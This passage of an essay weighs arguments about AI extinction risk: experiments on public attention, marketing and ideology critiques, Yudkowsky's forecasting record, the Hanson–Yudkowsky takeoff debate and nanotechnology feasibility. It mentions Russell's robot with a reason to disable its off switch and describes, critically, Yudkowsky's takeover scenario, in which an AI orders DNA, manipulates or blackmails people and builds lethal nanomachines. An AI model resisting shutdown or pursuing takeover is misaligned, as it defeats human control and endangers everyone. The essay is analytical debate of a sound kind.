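| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
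| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few would probably have fallen below that threshold by luck, and the adjustment corrects for that.

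The extinction headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, though only one is statistically significant after adjustment. The seventh, from the second study, is a fall of 0.42, which is the largest effect in the table and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. That fall alone would give the distraction claim some support, but it was probably noise, because the third study was larger and found no such fall.

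People in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

These experiments can't rule out every kind of distraction. Each person read five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from months of news coverage. The researchers then asked everyone directly about present harms, which would bring those harms to mind. Ratings also don't force people to choose between risks, since a person can give every danger a ten. In the first two studies people also ranked the risks, which does force a choice, but the article bases its test of distraction on the ratings. Emma Hoes's own description of the result is more modest than her paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than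 Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Newspapers have limited space, foundations have limited money and legislators have limited time, and they need not divide these the way the public divides its worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against the claim that extinction talk distracts individuals, but leaves open whether it distracts institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

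The data on institutions are patchy. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines as evidence that alarmist press coverage often follows extinction themes, but the research doesn't show what that coverage replaced. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023.

Funding for work on AI's present harms did not visibly fall. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for efforts that focused on present harms. These figures don't show whether any donors who might have supported such work chose to fund work on extinction risk instead.

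Government actions support both sides of this argument. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered the most powerful models but also discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on AI catastrophes, and signed many others on matters such as deepfakes. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already working on present harms. The government had also set up an institute around the time of the summit. In 2025 it changed the name to the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias.

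The summit's agenda is the clearest case of extinction warnings crowding out attention to present harms, and it is fairly mild. Nobody can say how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings, because ChatGPT raised interest in almost every AI topic. But the record does not fit the idea that attention to one concern always comes at the expense of the other.

Conversely, people already angry about what AI is doing may be more willing to believe that it could do something worse, though this is journalists' guesswork. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could end humanity, and his warning spread far beyond the technology press. Fortune (2026) suggested that worries about jobs and energy-hungry data centres had made the public readier to listen. A second Fortune article recalled that there was no such backlash when Geoffrey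 Hinton left Google to warn about AI in May 2023.

### Advertising

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Atlantic article *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023), also published as "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", collected objections from people who were suspicious of the statement.

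Bender told Wong that the warning "makes the product seem more powerful", so powerful that it might eliminate humanity. Wong called this a tacit advertisement. An investor who hears a company's product mentioned alongside nuclear weapons may well conclude that the company is worth investing in. Wong also thought the warnings protected the companies from blame, since they could later say they had begged for regulation.

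The critics thought the companies would also benefit from the rules that followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just asked the US Senate for a new agency to oversee AI. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called such proposals "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", arguing that the companies would shape the agency and weaken it. Days after his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI rules were too strict. He soon said OpenAI had no plans to leave. Wong's experts wanted companies to document their training data and governments to use antitrust and civil-rights law against them.

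Start-up investors made the argument without alleging bad faith. In TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, said doomers could be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms". Strict oversight is easier for large companies to handle because they have compliance departments and small ones don't.

The first reply to the claim that extinction warnings are marketing is that they predate today's AI companies. Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to promote, and OpenAI did not exist until 2015. Wong concedes that Altman wrote about the threat before OpenAI's founding, and that at least some of the signatories seem sincere. Many of those who warn have little to gain from selling AI. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement, is a university professor, and Yudkowsky wants the companies to stop. When a law professor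 argued in Undark that the doomsaying was marketing, a reader replied that the doomsayers may want others to believe the warnings because they believe them themselves.

Other sellers of AI have mostly dismissed the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for training AI, said he had never worried about the technology. If extinction warnings were such good advertising, these men would probably have used them too.

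All this shows that the companies did not invent the warnings to sell products, but they could still have made use of them, since sincere fear can also raise money. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email, released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is evidence that Altman took the danger seriously in private, but it was also a pitch to a rich man who already feared AI and who then became one of OpenAI's main early donors. Bender asked why anyone who thinks the technology so dangerous would still build it. The usual answer, which Altman's email contains, is that somebody worse will build it otherwise, and this gives people who fear AI a reason to invest in it.

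The effect on customers and the public is less clear. In 2026, Gizmodo called the early warnings "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction", but observed that executives were now telling everyone to calm down. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders as baffled that people had taken them at their word. If the warnings were marketing, they also hurt the companies. Wong returned to the subject in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), which describes the industry's apocalyptic voices as more panicked and "harder to dismiss".

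Settling what the companies intended would require internal memos, investor presentations and lobbying records. A memo recommending extinction warnings because they impress investors would greatly strengthen the claim, as would evidence that executives were frightened in public but relaxed in private. Whether the warnings work as advertising is a separate question, which an experiment could test by showing investors or business customers the same product with an extinction warning, an ordinary safety warning or no warning, and measuring what they would pay. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

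Comparing what companies ask for in general with how they respond to actual bills would help test the claim about rules. California's SB 1047 came close to such a test. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophes. A company that used extinction warnings to burden smaller rivals should have disliked that threshold, while one that truly wanted regulation should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. These responses don't fit a plot to burden start-ups, and OpenAI's opposition doesn't fit Altman's plea to the Senate. They fit rather well with Whittaker's suspicion that companies prefer regulation when it is a distant prospect.

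### Ideology

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thought the fear of extinction by AI revealed more about the people who had it than about machines. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) opens with Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies behave the same way, pursuing growth with total concentration and little regard for the consequences. He concluded that the industry's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", a phrase Salon (2017) quoted in its account of the essay.

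In Chiang's view, both the strawberry machine and the corporation lack insight, the ability to step back and recognise what one is doing. He wanted corporations to develop it. He said little about superintelligence itself, except that the idea is so vague that one could just as easily imagine it as a benevolent genie or a mathematician proving theorems no human could follow.

Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He liked the comparison between companies and superintelligence, since both could understand that people value many things and still pursue only one of them. But he did not see how the resemblance could show that a superintelligence was harmless. He wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He was also suspicious of diagnosing strangers with projection,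 because anyone can find resemblances between a theory and the people who hold it. As a parody, he argued that physicists must have invented black holes because famous physicists suck up all the university funding.

Alexander also pointed out that the theory did not come from Silicon Valley. Bostrom worked at Oxford, Alexander thought Yudkowsky was living in Chicago, and the technology billionaires took an interest later. The history supports him and goes back further, to Wiener, who had already used a business as his example.

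Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misread Chiang, whose subject was capitalism. One argued that the dangers of capitalism and runaway AI are connected, because companies that put money above all else are the most likely to build a runaway AI. That seems right, and it makes Chiang's essay more useful as a warning about the companies building AI than as a reason to stop worrying about the technology.

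In 2023, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued more broadly that the hope of utopia through AGI and the fear of extinction by it belong to the same worldview. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements variously hope to improve human bodies and minds with technology, settle space, create superhuman intelligence, reason better, do the most good and protect the distant future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents Gebru and Torres's paper as an explanation of why so many companies came to want AGI. The two traced that ambition to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

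Much of the genealogy is accurate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for example, were both involved with the Extropians early on. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the term captures something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars.

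But Ozy Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whatever they think about people in the distant future, people who expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about it, while those who don't will worry more about climate change. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which puts Torres closer to Yudkowsky on policy than to most people in the industry.

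An idea's origins can't show that it is false, but they may explain what its holders overlook. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that people focused on extinction claim to speak for all of humanity, though they are mostly white men and mostly come from elite universities and affluent, secular backgrounds. They could be right about the danger and still propose remedies that burden people they never consulted. Ideology explains the fears expressed on the mailing lists of the 1990s much better than those of Hinton and Bengio, who spent their careers in mainstream deep learning and became alarmed only when it started to work so well.

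## Do the failed early forecasts count against later warnings?

Yudkowsky expected a nanotechnology war before 2015 that never came, and his institute never built its AI. In April 2022 he wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that people could at best hope to die with dignity. The essay contained few new arguments, but it frightened many readers because of who wrote it. Some wondered whether his earlier alarms should make them worry less about this one.

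### Garfinkel's list

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, took up the question two months later in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He counted two of Yudkowsky's forecasts as fairly clear misses, the one about extinction by nanotechnology and the one that a handful of programmers at the institute could build AGI. He also counted the technical work behind that plan against Yudkowsky. According to its documentation, Flare, the institute's programming language, would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Garfinkel admitted that he had not evaluated this work properly, but knew of nothing promising that anyone had built on it.

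Garfinkel called three more cases disputable, because Yudkowsky seems to have been too sure but nobody can yet show that he was wrong. In the first, Yudkowsky expected AI to improve very suddenly, in one place and with little computing power. In the second, he recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% by the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had large gaps. The third is about "coherence arguments", which Yudkowsky put at the front of a 2016 introduction to AI risk. According to these arguments, a capable AI would act as if maximising some goal, because a theorem shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways does so. Critics such as the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that almost any behaviour maximises *something*, so the theorem is little help in predicting what an AI will do.

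Garfinkel described his own examples as "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He concluded only that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, which he called extremely high, and he thought the danger might deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

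### Youth, disavowal and selection

Several readers thought it unfair to bring up what a twenty-year-old had believed in 1999, and one compared it to criticising somebody's high-school essay. In his later reflections on the post, Garfinkel answered that few people that age decide a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation to prevent it and spend years working for it. The old forecast also closely resembles the new one, and he is right that this makes it relevant, though people's judgement changes between twenty and forty.

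Yudkowsky's disavowal of his early work is also relevant, but it doesn't erase his forecasts, and it counts in his favor only if he worked out what had gone wrong. Garfinkel found that Yudkowsky's accounts of his early mistakes mostly concern his belief that a superintelligence would be kind, with little about his dates. Yudkowsky had discussed the dates in a late 2021 essay, where he pointed out that almost nobody in 1999 attached probabilities to such forecasts, and that being plainly wrong had at least allowed him to notice his error. This rather proud admission does not explain why someone with his history should now be nearly certain.

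Garfinkel's choice of examples is a more serious problem for his argument, because anyone who has published predictions for 25 years will have made some bad ones. Garfinkel explained afterwards that he had read old papers and mailing lists and had come to think that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He picked the first examples that came to mind. When he realised he could not show they were typical, he labelled them cherry-picked and did not attempt a full count. He later called his central claim "importantly under-supported" and thought he might drop the example about coherence arguments, but he still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic predictions.

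Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the whole method was wrong. In the comments on the post, he wrote that for people who break new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that quieter people have cleaner records largely because they never claimed anything big. Another commenter thought that nobody in the world was better to listen to about AGI than Yudkowsky between about 2004 and 2014, though they agreed that he had been overconfident throughout. Garfinkel replied that having an idea first doesn't make someone a good judge of how likely it is to be true. He said a person can be early simply by accepting an idea before there is enough evidence for it, and may then grow attached to it.

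Ngo and Garfinkel wanted different things from an expert. Ngo wanted to know which ideas to take seriously, and originality matters a lot for that. But funders also need to know how likely AI is to cause doom. One commenter gave the example of work to prevent extinction by engineered pandemics. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, that work loses nearly all its value, because only one future in 10,000 survives long enough to benefit. If the chance is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value.

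### What one miss is worth

An example shows how much one failed forecast should lower our trust in a forecaster. Suppose that reliable forecasters get forecasts of this kind wrong 30% of the time, that unreliable ones get them wrong 90% of the time, and that a forecaster is equally likely to be either. Out of 100 of each, 30 reliable and 90 unreliable forecasters would be wrong, so only 30 of the 120 who were wrong would be reliable. One failed forecast therefore lowers the chance that a forecaster is reliable from 50% to 25%.

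A second, independent miss would lower it to 10%. But Yudkowsky's two clear misses both came from a belief that technology was about to accelerate enormously, so they were not independent, and the second should count for less.

Successes matter too, and a list of misses leaves them out. In this example a reliable forecaster gets a call right 70% of the time and an unreliable one only 10%, so a person with one miss and one success has a 70% chance of being reliable. Suppose a critic checks ten independent forecasts by one person and reports only that at least one failed. About 97 of the 100 reliable forecasters would have at least one failure in ten, as would practically all the unreliable ones, so the report should lower our trust only from 50% to 49%. Garfinkel's list is more informative than that, because he chose forecasts that had shaped Yudkowsky's career, but we can't say how much more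 without a full count of successes and failures.

The figure of 30% may also be too generous for predictions about AI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were spread over many decades, and more than a third of them fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, no matter when it was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were similar to non-experts', but in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that this comparison relied on a misread spreadsheet column, and they agreed with her.

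By that standard, Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate that self-improving AI would arrive in 2020 was ordinary, since it was 21 years ahead. If reliable forecasters miss such dates 70% of the time, one miss lowers the probability that a forecaster is reliable only from 50% to 44%. Yudkowsky's forecast of a nanowar is harder to excuse this way, because few other people expected one.

A forecaster's earlier misses make later warnings weaker evidence of danger, but do not make them evidence of safety. Suppose someone puts the danger from AI at 10% before hearing any warnings. A reliable forecaster would give a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not, while an unreliable one would give it 80% of the time either way. If the forecaster is equally likely to be either kind, a warning should raise the estimate from 10% to about 15%. If an earlier miss has already cut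 the chance of reliability to 25%, the same warning raises it to about 12%. Further misses would bring the result closer to 10% but never below it, because a warning from an unreliable forecaster is not evidence either way.

Failed forecasts don't weaken an argument that readers can check for themselves. Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot has a reason to disable its off switch no matter who describes it, and Wiener published his bottle factory example before Yudkowsky was born. But parts of the case for extinction, such as how quickly an AI could improve itself and how many new ideas that would take, still rely on someone's judgement. A forecaster's record matters on those points, and Yudkowsky's most detailed forecasts about them come from a debate in which his opponent also made forecasts.

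### A brain in a basement

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky in late 2008 on a blog they both wrote for, and again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the whole exchange in more than 700 pages. Scott Alexander, who followed it as a new reader of the blog, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, in which each technology helps people invent the next.

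Hanson imagined a company that owns tools for improving its own tools and plans to keep them to itself until it is productive enough to take over the world. He asked what would persuade anyone to invest in it. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and used its inventions to develop better ones. The team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that improving tools takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

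Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed because his tools did too little to improve the minds of the people using them, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would improve the mind doing the rewriting. At Jane Street he described a small team that finds some deep insights, goes down to the basement and comes back with an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen. He guessed that about ten insights might be enough, and that a mind roughly as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer.

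Garfinkel's post credits Yudkowsky with suggesting that economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week, but the number was Hanson's, and a footnote gives Yudkowsky's actual reply. Hanson measured capability by something like economic product. He reasoned that the world holds roughly ten billion people, so a machine able to take it over would have to be about ten orders of magnitude more capable than one person, and it would start out far below one person. Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings, so the machine would have to double its capability every two and a half hours to reach that level in a week.

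Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that it would take some years to bring an AI to the critical point, and that it would then become between a hundred and a million times more capable before it had nanotechnology, and more capable still afterwards. He added that his core argument did not depend on a one-week takeoff and would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI after the first year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

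Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about probability. "There is a chance he's right," Hanson told the audience at Jane Street, and he was happy for Yudkowsky to work on that possibility.

### How the debate looks now

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written in the months after GPT-4 came out in 2023, reviewed the book's predictions that later events had tested and put Hanson slightly ahead. Most of its judgments still look right in 2026.

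| Issue | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Very important | Much less important than insight | Hanson |
| AI designs | Will converge, so projects can share improvements | Will stay too different for much sharing | Mostly Hanson |
| Knowledge collected by people | Essential | A good design could skip most of it | Mostly Hanson |
| Cyc, a database of facts typed in by hand | Promising | Hopeless | Yudkowsky |
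| Computer copies of human brains | Slightly more likely to come before AI | Will come after AI | Yudkowsky |

Hanson was most clearly right about computing power. Deep learning took off in 2012 when researchers ran a fairly old method on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network. The leading systems now need data centres that cost billions of dollars, and nobody has produced anything comparable on a desktop. Designs have also converged. Most large models use one type of network, the transformer, and an improvement to it helps with text, speech and images.

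Readers of the review disputed its verdict on sharing. One objected that companies mostly train each new model from scratch, and that a language model can learn from another's output but can't directly take over what the other knows. The evidence on how much AI needs human knowledge is also mixed. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human Go players without studying a single human game, which Yudkowsky said supported his view. But language models, which can do far more things, learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had clearly been closer to right about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how many different tasks a single design could handle, neither of which the table covers.

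AI improved over many years, in public, at large companies that sold it to hundreds of millions of people, which counts against the picture of a brain in a basement. The central question is still open, however, because Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions about a machine that can do AI research on its own have not been tested. AI companies now use their systems to write much of their code. Hanson would expect this feedback loop to run into many small obstacles, while Yudkowsky would expect it to speed up until nobody could follow. If it did speed up like that inside a company with a vast data centre, Yudkowsky would have been right about the danger, even though he was wrong to expect it in a basement.

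### Forecasters who expected too little

The same rule has to apply to people who expected AI to progress slowly. Ng's and Brooks's talk of centuries has aged badly, and so has an estimate of Hanson's. He used to ask AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, without noticeable acceleration. At that pace the whole distance would take two to four centuries, but the pace did not stay constant.

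Some people have changed their minds very quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recalls that in October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would need another decade before they really worked. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Most of that decade is still to come, so his forecast has not failed, but he no longer sounded as if he expected to wait that long.

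The Forecasting Research Institute has a more systematic record. In 2022 it asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on other questions, to predict how well AI would do on three benchmarks by mid-2025. It also asked whether AI would by then have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. On average, the experts gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them only 9.7%. In 2026 the institute said that recent results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

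Yudkowsky had made a forecast about the same medal. In late 2021 he argued about the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected it to be fast but fairly smooth, with weaker versions of each ability arriving before strong ones. Yudkowsky expected bigger leaps. They struggled to find a near-term question they clearly disagreed on, and eventually chose the olympiad. Christiano published the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

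OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their gold-level results in July 2025. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. OpenAI arranged its own marking, while the olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's answers.

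All the forecasters had thought a gold medal unlikely, so they were all wrong if we only count hits and misses. A better method uses the probabilities they gave. A common penalty for an event that happens is −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave it. The penalty is zero for someone who was certain of the result, and it grows by one bit each time the probability halves.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Penalty in bits |
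|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| AI experts in the same survey | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | above 16% | below 2.6 |

Yudkowsky beat Christiano by at least one bit, so someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right about AI progress should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. This evidence is modest and might easily have gone the other way. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes another forecast of Christiano's, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Both of the 2025 models failed on the sixth problem. Although the medal came sooner than Christiano expected, DeepMind had come within one point of gold the year before, which is the kind of intermediate step his view predicts.

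Someone who underestimated AI progress can still be right about extinction. A forecaster might be surprised by a mathematics result, for example, and still be right that people will keep control of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between how accurate its participants had been about the near term and how much they feared AI in the long run. On that evidence, we can't use the forecasters' record to decide whose estimate of extinction to use.

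### What would settle it

A fair comparison would need every forecast that the main warners and sceptics published, not just the memorable ones. The people collecting them would have to fix the wording before checking the outcomes, then score each forecast against what a cautious contemporary would have said. The review of the Hanson debate partly met this standard by covering only one book, so that the reviewer could not search two whole careers for mistakes. The reviewer still found it painful to extract clear predictions, and recommended ignoring anyone who claims a great record without pointing to specific forecasts.

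New forecasts would be easier to score, but only if people are willing to make them. Yudkowsky has said that naming particular years is bad for clear thinking, which makes it hard to show whether he was right or wrong. The olympiad bet shows that scoring also depends heavily on the exact terms. In a clarification later added to the market's page, Christiano said he had meant an AI built before the contest, a detail that he and Yudkowsky had never properly settled.

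More useful bets would be on points where the two sides disagree, such as whether AI systems that do AI research make progress accelerate from year to year, or whether models that behave well in tests also behave well when they have real power. Forecasts of extinction itself can't be scored this way, because nobody would be left to record an extinction, and each year that people survive fits both a low estimate and, if the dangerous AI hasn't been built yet, a high one.

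## Does the extinction argument depend on nanotechnology?

In 1999 Yudkowsky expected people to destroy themselves in a war fought with nanotechnology. That war never came, and by 2008 he was describing how a superintelligence might invent nanotechnology and use it for its own ends. This version doesn't depend on human engineers making any progress, because the AI does the inventing. But chemists had already spent years asking Drexler whether anyone, however clever, could build such machines, and that question applies to an AI as well.

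### From email to nanomachines in a week

Yudkowsky set out the route in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). First, an AI works out how proteins fold. A protein is a long chain of small molecules whose folded shape largely determines what it does, so the AI could then design proteins for particular jobs. It emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order and ship it by courier. Someone the AI has paid, blackmailed or fooled mixes the vials. The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology.

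Yudkowsky imagined that all this might take about a week. He added that it was only the best plan he could think of. A mind a million times faster than ours would fit some 19,000 years of thinking into that week, and might find a better one.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, changes the final product to "diamondoid bacteria". These live on sunlight and elements from the air, ride the jet stream around the world, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. Everyone on Earth then "falls over dead within the same second".

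"Diamondoid bacteria" would be nanobots, not bacteria in any ordinary sense. A computational physicist who writes as titotal and simulates materials at this scale traced the phrase to a September 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky and found no scientific paper that used it (titotal, 2023, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*). Most chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, but nanotechnology enthusiasts use it for almost any very stiff, strongly bonded material.

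Yudkowsky called the scenario his "lower-bound model". If a human can think of one way to kill everybody, a superintelligence can do at least that well, so he didn't much mind whether the details were right. But the scenario sets no lower bound if nobody could build diamondoid bacteria, or if it would take even a superintelligence a century. Yudkowsky knew this, and wrote that existing detailed analysis of what looked like physically attainable machines was "sufficient to carry the point". Most of that analysis comes from Drexler and the people who followed him.

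### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known scientific opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a football-shaped form of carbon. Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. In "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", an article in the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*, he wrote that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

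Smalley argued that a chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so a robot arm that puts one atom in place has to control the neighbours too. Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* records that he had already told a reporter in 1997 that 10 or 20 atoms matter in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, which makes up to 60 movements to control. A robot could have more fingers, but the fingers are made of atoms themselves, and not enough of them will fit in the space where the reaction happens, which is about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom may bond to the finger carrying it and fail to come off in the right place.

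Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003 that nobody had proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed the letter and the three that followed. Drexler's machines would hold a whole reactive molecule and press it against the right spot. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded together, so the machine would not have to hold each one. Drexler pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do precise chemistry without fingers.

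Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that this would limit what the robot could make. The enzymes we know work in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, and biology has never produced steel, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. A robot that worked without water, he wrote, would need a whole area of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and most unwanted reactions would be prevented by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that Drexler was describing a pretend world. He wrote that pushing two molecules together causes a reaction, but usually not the one you want, and he doubted that more than a very few reactions would work reliably this way. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around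 him of having "scared our children".

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, treated the exchange as a concession because Smalley "now agrees" that assemblers could use tools like enzymes. Smalley had already said so to Pescovitz six years earlier. Another sceptic, writing in the Soft Machines blog post *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, thought that he had not. That seems fair, since Smalley spent much of his effort on a design that Drexler had not proposed. But Smalley's question about which reactions would work was a good one, and Drexler answered it mainly by pointing to his own 1992 theoretical book.

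Yudkowsky's scenario depends on one point that Smalley and Drexler agreed on and one that they disputed. They agreed that molecules like proteins can build things very precisely in water, which is what the step with the vials and the beaker requires. They disagreed about how anyone could get from there to dry machines made of something like diamond. Smalley's limits would matter a lot if an AI were trying to manufacture computers, but less if it were only trying to kill people, since a virus like smallpox can do that without steel or other materials that biology can't make.

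### Drexler steps back from grey goo

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering were studying nanotechnology in the same years. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants at a workshop for the study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. When the final report came out in July 2004, one panel member dismissed grey goo as "science fiction", according to Grist's *U.K. Nanotech Study Panel Urges Caution*. The panel was more worried about nanoparticles, and The Register's *Scientists call for nanotech caution* (2004) reports that the panel wanted the government to prohibit "free" nanoparticles until scientists knew more about them, and to put nanoparticles and nanotubes through the safety tests that new chemicals face.

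Drexler himself had backed away from the grey goo scenario the month before. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves, because systems without them are simpler and more efficient. University of Toronto Magazine describes another of their arguments, that natural chemicals vary too much for one kind of machine to feed on everything.

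The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), made this sound like a full recantation, but it still called runaway replicators "theoretically possible". In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that talk of goo had distracted from serious issues such as strategic competition. He no longer worried much about an accident, but he still worried about how people might deliberately use the technology.

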